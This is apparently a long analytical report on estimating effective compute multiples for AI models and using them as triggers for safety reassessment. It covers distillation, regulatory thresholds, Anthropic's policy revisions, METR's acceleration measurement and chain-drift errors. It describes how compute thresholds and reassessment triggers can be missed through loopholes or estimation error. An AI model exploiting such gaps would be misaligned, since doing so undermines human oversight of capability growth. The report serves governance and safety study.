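Counting only the student's training run leaves out the teacher's contribution. If the developer trains another 3-unit student a year later with a far stronger teacher, this convention gives a multiple of 1× between the two students. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that such progress is common, and that distillation from steadily improving large models mostly explains why running a model of a given quality takes less compute each year. Byrnes expects that better data, including distilled data, also reduces the compute needed for training,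 but he can't say by how much.

Adding the generation compute does not account for the teacher's quality, since 5 units add the same amount to the count whether the teacher is good or poor. The count also depends on how much output the developer throws away. If the 5 units covered only the samples it kept, and it kept one in ten, generation would have used 50 units. The count would then be 53 units, or 5.3×, and the student would need an assessment after all.

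Counting a share of the teacher's training compute toward the student requires a rule for dividing it, and any rule is arbitrary. In the example, the student's multiple drops from 2.8× to 1.8× if ten developers use the teacher instead of five, although the student is the same. Counting all of the teacher's training compute ignores how much the student learned, so a student trained on one page of the teacher's output would be assigned the full 100 units. If another company trained the teacher, the developer may not know how much compute it used.

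A developer can match performance without knowing anything about the teacher, but only once the student is trained. Before training the full-size student, the developer can train smaller ones on the same generated data and extrapolate their scores to the full size. This is risky because, as with DistilBERT, a gain that is large for a small student may shrink as the student approaches the limit of what the teacher's outputs can teach it. Matching performance also misses any differences the tests don't measure.

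### How official rules count generated data

Regulators count compute to decide which models a rule covers rather than to compare models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include the compute used to generate any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. It need not count the compute used to train the teacher or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Under these rules, the student in the example has 8 units. An earlier draft, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have let developers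 estimate the generation compute for data from another company's model.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a different rule in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count the compute used to produce a teacher's probabilities when these feed directly into the student's training, but not the compute used to generate standard datasets that other models could reuse. If the example's generated text counts as such a dataset, the student has only 3 units. They would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together take less than 20% of the total, which would cover the 15% in Tramel's example.

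Industry rules cover less. *Measuring Training Compute*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model but doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. Epoch AI excludes synthetic data generation from its compute estimates, and several of the statistical studies of yearly gains rely on those estimates.

These rules exclude the teacher's training, which is usually the largest part of the compute behind a student. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list knowledge distillation among the legal loopholes in compute thresholds. A developer that used the Commission's count for its own trigger would have the same loophole.

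### How far a student's abilities extend beyond the tests

If a student model is much better on the tested tasks than on others, matching performance on those tasks overstates its general ability. If it has picked up an untested skill, the effective compute multiple may be too low for that skill. There is some evidence of both, mostly from small models.

The clearest case of a narrow gain is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on it. Further training on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% as much compute as the original training, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. That nearly matches a model ten times its size on this test, but Erben and colleagues write that smaller models seem to lack larger models' flexibility to reason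 across domains. They cite recent work suggesting that reasoning improves across a broader range of tests at about 1.6 billion parameters.

The Phi models are further evidence of this. According to Tramel, building a training set from scratch narrows what the model learns, because nobody can list everything it should know, and users find that it lacks abilities they expected. Later Phi versions went back to mixing in web text. Tramel also cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which reworded web text caused no degradation, but textbook-style text did when it made up a large share of the data. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can erase rare knowledge, though mixing in real data prevents this. A student's multiple on a standard benchmark is therefore least reliable for obscure subjects when the student's training data is mostly synthetic.

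Synthetic data can also make a student unexpectedly strong in obscure subjects. In one study that Tramel cites, researchers used a model to turn source text into varied study material, such as timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this material recalled rare facts as well as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. If a developer did this with technical literature on pathogens, the student could be far ahead of the last assessed model in that field yet still look ordinary on a general test.

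Some gains appear only after later training. Another study compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, one of them with 20% reasoning data in the mix. After pretraining, the reasoning data raised the score on a coding test from about 41% to 50%. After reinforcement learning, it raised the score on a harder coding test from 13% to 32%. Because the tests differ, a developer can't convert the scores into comparable multiples. But they suggest that matching performance straight after pretraining, when Anthropic's metric applied, could miss much of what synthetic data contributes.

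A student model can also score well on benchmarks because its training data resembled them. In his review of software progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that training aimed at benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent, but he says he can't be more precise.

As with any change of data, the developer needs a separate multiple for each dangerous domain. It should measure these after the later training, when more of the gains from synthetic data have appeared. If the developer generated the data itself, its prompts to the teacher show which subjects and skills the data covers, so it can test those first. A developer that bought the data has no such record unless the seller provides one.

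## What developers have published about their own estimates

Developers seldom publish the method they used to estimate an effective compute multiple, or the number they got. Most of what is public comes from Anthropic, starting with one model in 2024.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it described the model as an improvement on Claude 3 Opus but said it did not reach the 4× threshold in effective compute at which the company would run its full evaluation protocol. Anthropic also reported that the new model solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. In that test, a model has to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source codebase, given a plain-language description.

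Anthropic stated which side of the trigger the model fell on, but not how close it came. The multiple could have been 1.5× or 3.9×.

The 26-point gain on the coding test is equivalent to 4× the compute if each doubling under the old recipe would have added 13 points. The multiple on this test is therefore below 4× only if each doubling would have added more than 13 points, which is a steep curve. Checking this would take scores from several sizes of model trained with the Claude 3 recipe, along with the compute used to train each.

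Anthropic may still have been right about the overall multiple, because coding was probably only one part of its measure. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the policy's October 2024 revision, the original version required an evaluation after every 4× jump in effective compute, even during training, and another every three months to monitor fine-tuning. If much of the improvement came from fine-tuning on code, it would have counted towards the three-month rule instead of the 4× rule.

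Outside commentators took the coding result as a sign that the 4× threshold might be too high. One thought a model that nearly doubles the previous score on a realistic test should get a full evaluation, and would have set a lower threshold for that reason. The ratio of two percentages is weak evidence by itself, since going from 4% to 7% gives a slightly larger ratio. The same commentator also proposed a check that avoids this problem. The developer would predict each dangerous-capability score from its compute metric before testing, and would reconsider both the metric and the threshold if a model beat the prediction by 10% or more. Nobody outside Anthropic knew whether it had predicted the 64% score.

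Others asked how Anthropic had calculated the multiple. One had seen no detailed description and recalled only that Anthropic had linked to a few papers on using training loss as a predictor. The choice of method could matter for this model, because its lower price suggested that Anthropic had trained a smaller network on more data than is compute-optimal. For such models, the physical and performance interpretations of effective compute give different results.

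In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) points to overviews of its capability assessments for both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It evidently did test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 4× rule determined only whether the full protocol was required.

### The buffer Anthropic could not measure

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. One shortfall concerned the 6× "scaling buffer" the policy had called for, a margin in effective compute between the model under test and a dangerous level of capability. With a test after every 4× increase in effective compute, a true 6× buffer would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare.

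Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it relied on empirical observations and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Predicting the buffer requires predicting what a model could do with 6× the effective compute. A developer that can't do this may still measure its multiple accurately in terms of loss, but it can't link that multiple to a score on a dangerous-capability test. Without that link, nobody can say whether 4× is a safe distance between assessments.

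Anthropic also found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. But Davidson and colleagues had estimated that, on some tests, techniques of this kind improve results as much as multiplying training compute several times or more, so an assessment without them can make the last assessed model look weaker than it was.

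Anthropic's revised policy replaced the 6× buffer with informal forecasts but kept the 4× trigger. If a model came out just below a dangerous threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the default 4× until stronger protections were in place.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls the revision weaker than the original, mainly because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had reached the 4× or six-month threshold, instead of committing to a full assessment at least every six months. The objection also applies to measuring effective compute, because a developer that doesn't say when it will calculate the multiple could pass 4× some time before it checks.

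### Statements about later models

There is little need to publish an effective compute multiple for a model that is extensively tested anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a wide range of safety tests that the company ran before release, in line with its policy.

Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, by ranking it against the company's other models. Anthropic called it the most capable Sonnet model but said it "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the larger Opus and Mythos models. Because Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research ability, the company concluded that it did not cross the policy's threshold for automated research.

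An argument of this form avoids nearly all the difficulties of estimating compute. It doesn't require a scaling curve, an exponent or a floor, only an assessed model that beats the new one on every relevant test. But it works only for models behind the frontier. Once a new model is ahead on even one test, the developer has to decide how large a lead is too large, which is what the multiple was meant to help decide.

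Anthropic has increasingly relied on judgement to assess its most capable models. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. This promise works like a trigger, since whether more work is due depends on how a new model compares with an earlier one, but Anthropic gave no number for "clearly exceeding".

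### Thirty-five times a year

The only full calculation Anthropic has published is for industry-wide growth in effective compute. In version 2.2 of its policy, it multiplied its yearly factors for 2018 to 2024 (4.2× for training compute, 2.8× for better algorithms and 3× for improvements after pretraining) and got 35× a year.

Anthropic needed this figure for one of its most serious thresholds, at which AI systems would dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it used to grow in two. At 35× a year, two years of growth is 35², or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×.

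The informal 3× is the only factor without a published source, so it is worth seeing what happens if it is wrong by a factor of two:

| Factor for gains after pretraining | Growth per year | Two years' growth | Time to grow 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (halved) | 18× | 310× | 5.8 months |
| 3× (Anthropic's figure) | 35× | 1,200× | 4.7 months |
| 6× (doubled) | 71× | 5,000× | 3.9 months |

The yearly figure is proportional to the informal factor, but the threshold for a dramatic acceleration is proportional to its square. That threshold differs by a factor of 16 between the top and bottom rows, while the time to grow 4× differs by only about two months.

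The 2.8× factor is also uncertain. Anthropic took it from Epoch AI's account of the study by Ho and colleagues. Replacing it with that study's original limits of 1.8× and 6.3×, and leaving the other two factors unchanged, gives a product of 23× to 79× a year.

The policy also used "effective compute" in two senses. The acceleration threshold included the 3× for gains after pretraining, but the 4× trigger did not. Without the 3×, the threshold would be about 140× over two years, roughly a seventh of the published 1,000×. Anyone applying the policy would have had to know which sense was meant and, whenever a competitor had the most capable model, estimate that model's compute and recipe.

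### What replaced the 4× trigger

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the 4× figure appears only in the list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

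OpenAI and Google have dropped their intervals too.

The idea partly survives in the acceleration threshold of Anthropic's current policy, which requires, among other things, that AI capabilities improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, for a 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would mean roughly 81× a year. The 9× is an illustration, not an estimate, so the difference between 81× and the earlier 1,000× does not mean that Anthropic lowered its threshold twelvefold.

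Anthropic has clarified the rule more than once. In version 3.1, it specified that the rule meant double the progress in capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, it decided that progress would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but progress stayed level because other sources of growth were running out. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

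### A measured pace, with an error range

The new rule depends on a rate of progress. METR published a measurement of this rate in November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express quotes the main result in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

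This is a rate of progress rather than a gap between two models, but a developer can convert one into the other by assuming that index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the Rosetta Stone formula. A pace 1.9 times as fast then raises the yearly multiple of effective compute to the power 1.9. Starting from Anthropic's illustrative 9× a year, the result is 65×, and METR's interval becomes 27× to 470×, which is proportionally much wider than the interval for the pace.

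The estimate also depends on which models go into it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's system cards had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 for a Haiku model. The figure reached 1.9 when METR added recent models that Anthropic had not released. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who fit a trend to released models therefore lack the data that raised the estimate most.

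Reviewers with access to a developer's internal data can still disagree with the developer. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, most of which the public can't see. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

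Anthropic has published which rule it applied, when, and what it decided. In both 2024 and 2026, however, it kept private much of the information needed to judge whether the measurement behind a decision was sound, namely the benchmark scores, the compute figures and the fitting method.

Within days of METR's report, Anthropic changed its position on the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, the company filed an amendment to its share prospectus in which it determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two documents are compatible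 because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns a trend.

A faster pace also means that effective compute grows more in the three to six months between Risk Reports. At the illustrative 9× a year, it would grow 1.7× to 3×, which would have stayed within the old 4× trigger. At 1.9 times that pace, it would grow 2.8× to 8×. A model released late in the interval could then be well past 4×, and whether it got its own analysis would depend on whether Anthropic judged it "significantly more capable".

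## How errors grow when comparisons are chained across model generations

By the time a developer needs a multiple for a new model, the last assessed model may be several releases old. The developer may have rewritten its training code, changed the tokenizer or deleted some of the data, and so be unable to train models with the old recipe. The old model may score close to chance on current tests, and the new one close to 100% on tests from two years ago. The software that ran the old model's coding tasks may have stopped working.

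Consecutive releases are easier to compare because they have more in common, and the team usually measured each step while developing the newer model. A developer can therefore make a chained comparison between more distant models by multiplying the estimates for the steps between them. If model B has 1.5× the effective compute of model A, and model C has 2× that of B, the chained estimate is that C has 3× the effective compute of A.

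### Comparing each model only with the last release

A simpler rule would skip the multiplication and ask whether each new model is 4× ahead of the one before it. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then makes four releases, each with 1.5× the effective compute of its predecessor:

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5× | 1.5× |
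| Second | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| Third | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Fourth | 1.5× | 5.1× |

The simpler rule never triggers an assessment, so after ten such releases the newest model would have 58× the effective compute of the last fully assessed model.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by using the last assessed model as its reference. The current policy uses as references all models whose relevant risks the company has already analysed in public, including in a system card. If every release comes with such an analysis, the reference moves forward each time. This is harmless if each analysis rests on its own evidence, but if each relies mainly on the model being only slightly ahead of the last, small steps could add up to a large one. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports limit how long this could go on, because they cover every publicly deployed model.

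Keeping the last assessed model as the reference prevents this drift, but the chain then gets longer with every release.

### Random errors and steady biases

Each estimated multiple is off by some factor, so errors multiply along a chain of comparisons and their logarithms add. Suppose each link has a typical error of a factor of 1.5, meaning that the natural logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of ln 1.5, or 0.41. About two-thirds of estimates for a single link will be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and 95% within a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.41), or 2.2.

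If the errors of the links are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of links. For three links, the 95% range is a factor of e^(1.96 × √3 × 0.41), or 4.0, either way. If the three links multiply to 3×, the 95% range for the true multiple is 0.75× to 12×, so the developer couldn't be sure that the new model had more effective compute than the assessed one.

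A steady bias grows faster than random error, in proportion to the number of links. If every link is 10% too high, the total is 1.33× too high after three links and 1.61× too high after five. This hardly matters when the typical random error of each link is a factor of 1.5, because the bias would match the accumulated random error only after 18 links. But if careful measurement reduces the typical random error of each link to a factor of 1.1, the bias is as large as the random error at the first link and larger from the second onwards.

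Lucky experiments and under-tuned baselines tend to make the estimate for every link too high, and leaving out gains made after pretraining makes every estimate too low.

### Errors that the links share

The square-root rule assumes that an error in one link has nothing to do with an error in the next. Links from the same laboratory usually have much in common, such as the test set, the assumed loss floor and the method of tuning. The table shows the 95% range, as a factor either way, when each link has a typical error of 1.5:

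| Links | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 11 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 22 | 53 |

A wrong scaling exponent produces a shared error. The multiple for a link is the ratio of reducible losses raised to the power 1/α, so a wrong α changes the logarithm of every link's multiple by the same proportion. Suppose a developer assumes α = 0.1 and finds three links of 1.5× each, for a total of 3.4×. If the true exponent is 0.12, each link is about 1.4× and the total is about 2.8×.

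Repeating the measurements doesn't reveal an error that every run shares. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the experiment on seven years of recipes and corpora, Patel and Han calculated error bars by simulating their whole estimation procedure many times. They still expected the real uncertainty in the multipliers for model recipes to be larger, because they had tuned few of the settings.

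Some shared errors cancel, however. Suppose the developer measures model B once and uses that result in both A→B and B→C. If B's score is too high by luck, the first link is too high and the second is too low by the same factor. When every model has one measured loss on one test, and the developer uses one scaling curve throughout, the middle model drops out entirely:

(R_A ÷ R_B)^(1/α) × (R_B ÷ R_C)^(1/α) = (R_A ÷ R_C)^(1/α)

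Comparing model A with B and then B with C gives exactly the same error as comparing A with C directly, provided the developer changes nothing between the two comparisons and reuses the same measurement of B. Changing the test or the curve, for example, or measuring B again for the second comparison adds error.

### Chain drift in price indices

Economists have studied this problem for decades, because the products in a consumer price index also keep changing. Statisticians can compare each month's prices directly with those of a fixed base period, or they can multiply together the changes from month to month. In data from shop checkouts, products come and go so quickly that an index with a fixed base soon stops representing what people buy, while chained indices often show unrealistically large price changes, a fault known as chain drift (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2023).

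The IMF's *Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indices*, part of its guidance on price statistics, defines an index as having chain drift if it does not return to 1 when prices return to their base-period levels. The main cause is discount sales.

Suppose a carton of juice and a loaf of bread each cost 10, and a household buys 10 of each. In the second month, juice is on sale at 5, and the household buys 30 cartons and 5 loaves. In the third month, juice is back at 10. A Laspeyres index, which weights each price change by the earlier month's purchases, falls to 0.75 in the second month, because the original basket now costs 150 instead of 200. The next link uses the second month's basket, whose cost rises from 200 to 350, a factor of 1.75. The chained index is then 0.75 × 1.75, or about 1.31, although every price is back where it started.

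The drift can be very large in real data. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox report chained estimates of price change ranging from −1.42% to −25.78% with a Fisher index, which uses the purchases of both periods, and from 17.22% to 9,548% with a Laspeyres index. Combining the weekly data into months did not eliminate the Fisher index's downward drift, and in some cases neither did combining them into quarters.

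Effective compute can drift in the same way if the developer changes how heavily it weights each test from one link to the next. Suppose model B is 2× ahead of the last assessed model, A, on code but 2× behind it on prose, and model C is exactly as capable as A. If the developer measures A→B on code and B→C on prose, each link is 2× and the chained estimate is 4×. The developer would then reassess even though C is no better than A. Measuring A→B on prose and B→C on code would give 0.25×.

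Drift is a smaller risk for an AI developer than for a statistical agency. A developer might chain four or five comparisons where an agency chains hundreds, and models seldom get worse and then recover, the way prices fall and rebound. But agencies have far more data for each comparison.

### Progress measured against LSTMs and against dense Transformers

A chain also needs the same baseline throughout. In the mixture-of-experts example from Gundlach and colleagues, if a mixture of experts is worth a constant 2× over a dense Transformer, the gain of the same series of models grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against dense Transformers.

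The growth against LSTMs comes from the difference in scaling exponents, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.39. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of notable models grows 4.1× a year. The compute of a matching LSTM would then grow 4.1^1.39, or about 7.1×, a year. Dividing by the 4.1× growth in physical compute leaves a factor of 1.7 a year, close to their 63%. This factor looks like algorithmic progress even though nobody has improved the algorithm in this example.

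Suppose a developer keeps its Transformer recipe and triples its compute. The increase in effective compute is 3× measured against that recipe but 3^1.39, or 4.6×, measured against LSTMs, so a 4× trigger would require an assessment only under the LSTM baseline. The right baseline is the recipe of the last assessed model, because the developer has tested what that recipe can do. Published yearly rates often start from much older models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that estimates anchored to old baselines may overstate progress relative to current ones. A developer that uses such a rate to fill a gap in its chain also adopts the rate's baseline.

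### A new paradigm

The choice of which training method to measure effective compute against matters most when a developer adopts a fundamentally different way of training. Suppose, as an invented and extreme case, that doubling compute under a new method improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase under the old one. The developer's first model trained with the new method is as capable as the last assessed model, and its second uses twice as much compute as the first. The second model then has 2× the effective compute of the last assessed model when measured against the new method, and 1,000× when measured against the old one.

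Anthropic's definition scales up the baseline model's compute, so it would give 1,000×. Nobody could check that number, because if the baseline took 10²⁵ FLOP, the old recipe would need 10²⁸ FLOP to match the new model, and it might stop improving long before then. The exact figure doesn't matter for a trigger, though, because any multiple in the hundreds is enough to require an assessment.

The harder problem comes after that assessment, when the new model becomes the reference and effective compute is measured against its recipe. A 4× trigger now allows two doublings under the new recipe, which would have been a millionfold increase under the old one. If the developer keeps the same trigger, the gap in ability between assessments could become far larger. The developer would have to choose a smaller trigger for the new paradigm, perhaps by measuring how much test scores rose with a 4× increase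 under the old recipe and finding the multiple that produces the same rise under the new one.

### Links with different metrics or scales

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain for a fixed performance metric, so a chain that uses loss for its first link and a coding test for its second has no single metric. Suppose A→B is 2× on prose and 4× on code, and B→C is 1.5× on prose and 3× on code (invented figures). A direct comparison puts C 3× ahead of A on prose and 12× ahead on code. A chain that uses prose for one link and code for the other gives 6× in either order, which is wrong for both prose and code.

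Published rates of algorithmic progress can be similar even when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Two are for the compute needed to train a model and the third is for the compute needed to run one, so Byrnes doesn't regard their agreement as confirmation. A developer that used a training rate for one link in the chain and a running rate for the next would be mixing different quantities that happen to be about the same size.

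A link measured in small experiments can also differ greatly from one measured between full-size models, even if both measurements are accurate. According to Forethought, the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper implied a total gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Even on one metric at full scale, a chain can disagree with the direct comparison if each link uses its own recipe's curve. Suppose A's recipe has a scaling exponent of 0.08 and B's has 0.10, with the same floor. On A's curve, B is 1.9× ahead of A. On B's curve, C is 2× ahead of B, so the chain puts C 3.8× ahead of A. But A's curve is flatter, so the improvement from B to C takes 2^(0.10 ÷ 0.08), or 2.4×, as much compute on it, which puts C 4.5× ahead of A in the direct comparison. If a 4× increase triggers an assessment, a developer relying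 on the chain would miss one that was required.

The chain errs in this direction whenever recipes scale better from one generation to the next, as developers intend. A developer that knows the exponents can correct the later link by raising it to the power α_B ÷ α_A, but any error in the exponents carries over into the correction.

### Ways to shorten the chain

A developer can avoid the intermediate comparisons by retraining the old recipe at small scale, fitting its curve again, and reading the new model's multiple directly from that curve. On the ladder described earlier, with five sizes up to 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the old recipe's runs would take about 1.5% of the full run's compute, not counting tuning. The developer must have kept the old code, tokenizer, settings and a copy of the data, and may no longer have the right to use some of that data.

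The last assessed model gives one full-scale point on the old curve, and the developer should tie the curve to it. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between exponents, their total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× with the curve tied to the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× with the constant A held fixed instead. Even the narrower range is wide, but the curves had to extend to about a million times the anchor's compute, while a developer with a full-size anchor would extend them to only a few times its compute.

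Keeping the last assessed model as an anchor costs less than retraining it. The developer stores the model and the software needed to run it, and tests it alongside every successor on a fixed set of tests. The tests become less useful over time, so the developer has to start with some that are much too hard and keep them away from the people who choose the training data. A fixed test set also omits newer kinds of task, much as a price index with a fixed base omits newer products. Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, names this lack of matching and chain drift as the two main problems with checkout data. An index can't compare the price of a product with its price in a month when nobody sold it. Likewise, if the old model fails every problem in a new test, the comparison shows only that the new model is better.

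Before a test stops being useful, the developer can run it alongside its replacement for a while. If only model B takes both tests, its two scores show where the new scale starts relative to the old one, but not whether a point on the new test represents as much compute as a point on the old one. Checking that requires at least two models of different ability to take both tests, and using more models reduces the effect of an unlucky score for any one of them. The developer has to choose the replacement while the old test still works, and pays for both sets of tests during the overlap.

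### Checking A→B→C against A→C

A developer that can compare A with C directly can check the chained estimate against that comparison. Chessa (2023), of Statistics Netherlands, describes an index as free of chain drift when direct and indirect comparisons between two periods agree, a property called transitivity.

Comparing a chained estimate with a direct one is a weak check when the estimates are noisy. If the direct estimate and both links in the chain have independent typical errors of a factor of 1.5, chance alone will make the two results differ by up to a factor of 4.0 in 95% of cases. A developer that found 2× one way and 6× the other could not conclude that anything was wrong. With typical errors of a factor of 1.1, the results will differ by up to a factor of 1.4 in 95% of cases, so a threefold gap would be a clear warning that the links differ in metric, scale or yardstick.

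Passing the check doesn't prove that the estimates are right, because a chain calculated with one wrong exponent throughout agrees perfectly with a direct comparison that uses the same exponent. The check also takes extra work, since it requires the direct comparison that chaining was meant to avoid. A developer might run it every second or third release, while the tests and code of the last assessed model still work.

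When the direct and chained estimates differ, price statisticians often average all the available routes using a multilateral method. Białek (2022) traces these methods to comparisons of price levels between countries, where the result should not depend on which country serves as the base. One of them, GEKS, compares two periods by taking the geometric mean of the routes through every period in the data, including the two themselves. Applied to three models, it counts the direct estimate twice and the chained estimate once. If A→B is 1.5×, B→C is 1.8× and A→C is 3.2× directly, the chain gives 2.7× and GEKS gives (3.2² × 2.7)^(1/3), or 3.0×. GEKS also adjusts the two links to 1.59× and 1.90×, which multiply to the same 3.0×. If the three original estimates have independent errors, each typically a factor of 1.5, GEKS reduces the typical error in the A→C estimate to a factor of about 1.4.

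This average has its own weaknesses. GEKS makes the results consistent even if they disagreed because two recipes scale differently, in which case the answer does depend on the yardstick. Białek notes elsewhere that the common multilateral indices fail the identity test, so they may not return to 1 when prices return to their original values but purchases don't. Melser and Webster (2021), in *Multilateral Methods, Substitution Bias, and Chain Drift*, add that some of these methods could, at least in theory, suffer from substitution bias, the error that arises when buyers switch to cheaper goods. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) compared the leading methods on eight years of data in 178 product categories and write that none is universally accepted yet.

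Every new model also changes the earlier estimates, as C changed the link from A to B. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2022) explain that statistical agencies usually can't revise a published consumer price index, so they extend the old series and accept some drift, though not the explosive kind. A developer can revise its estimates. If a model that it released at an estimated 3.8× turns out to have been at 4.2×, the developer can still carry out the full assessment, but by then people will have been using the model.

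## Setting a cautious bound when the estimate decides whether to reassess

Suppose a developer estimates that a new model has 3× the effective compute of one it has already assessed, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, and its trigger for reassessment is 4×. Despite the uncertainty, it has to either run a full assessment or rely on the old one. Assessing a model that is really at 2× would waste about a month of its testers' time, but skipping one that is really at 5× could mean people use the model for months before anyone checks whether it has gained a dangerous skill.

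A developer that simply compares 3× with 4× treats these two mistakes as equally bad, since its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is hard to defend when the trigger is meant to prevent the second mistake.

### Comparing the upper end of the range with the trigger

A more cautious rule is to reassess when the upper end of the estimated range reaches the trigger, even if the middle does not. The upper end can be a one-sided 95% bound, which the true multiple exceeds in only 5% of cases. The bound is one-sided because an estimate that is too high only wastes time.

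Suppose the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate scatters around the logarithm of the true multiple in a bell curve. With a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the bound is

upper bound = estimate × e^(1.645 × ln 1.5) ≈ estimate × 1.95.

The bound reaches 4× when the estimate is 4 ÷ 1.95, or about 2.05×. That becomes the working trigger. Errors grow along a chain of comparisons, so with three independent links of this quality the working trigger falls to about 1.26×. It depends heavily on the precision of each link:

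| Typical error of each link | Working trigger, one link | Working trigger, three links |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.4× | 3.0× |
| 1.2 | 3.0× | 2.4× |
| 1.5 | 2.05× | 1.26× |
| 2 | 1.3× | 0.56× |

In the last row, the developer would have to reassess after three links even if it estimated that the new model had much less effective compute than the old one, so a chain that uncertain can almost never justify skipping an assessment.

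For a single link with an error of 1.5, the chance that the true multiple is above 4× is:

| Estimate | Chance that the true multiple exceeds 4× |
|---|---|
| 2× | 4% |
| 2.5× | 12% |
| 3× | 24% |
| 3.5× | 37% |
| 4× | 50% |

These chances also assume a flat prior, meaning the developer considered every value of the logarithm equally likely before measuring. A different prior can change them a lot. If past releases had led the developer to expect about 2×, give or take a factor of 1.5, an estimate of 3× would leave only a 4% chance that the true value is above the trigger. If the developer had expected 5× instead, the chance would be 46%. A team eager to release can usually find reasons to expect a small gain, so the flat prior is probably the safer convention.

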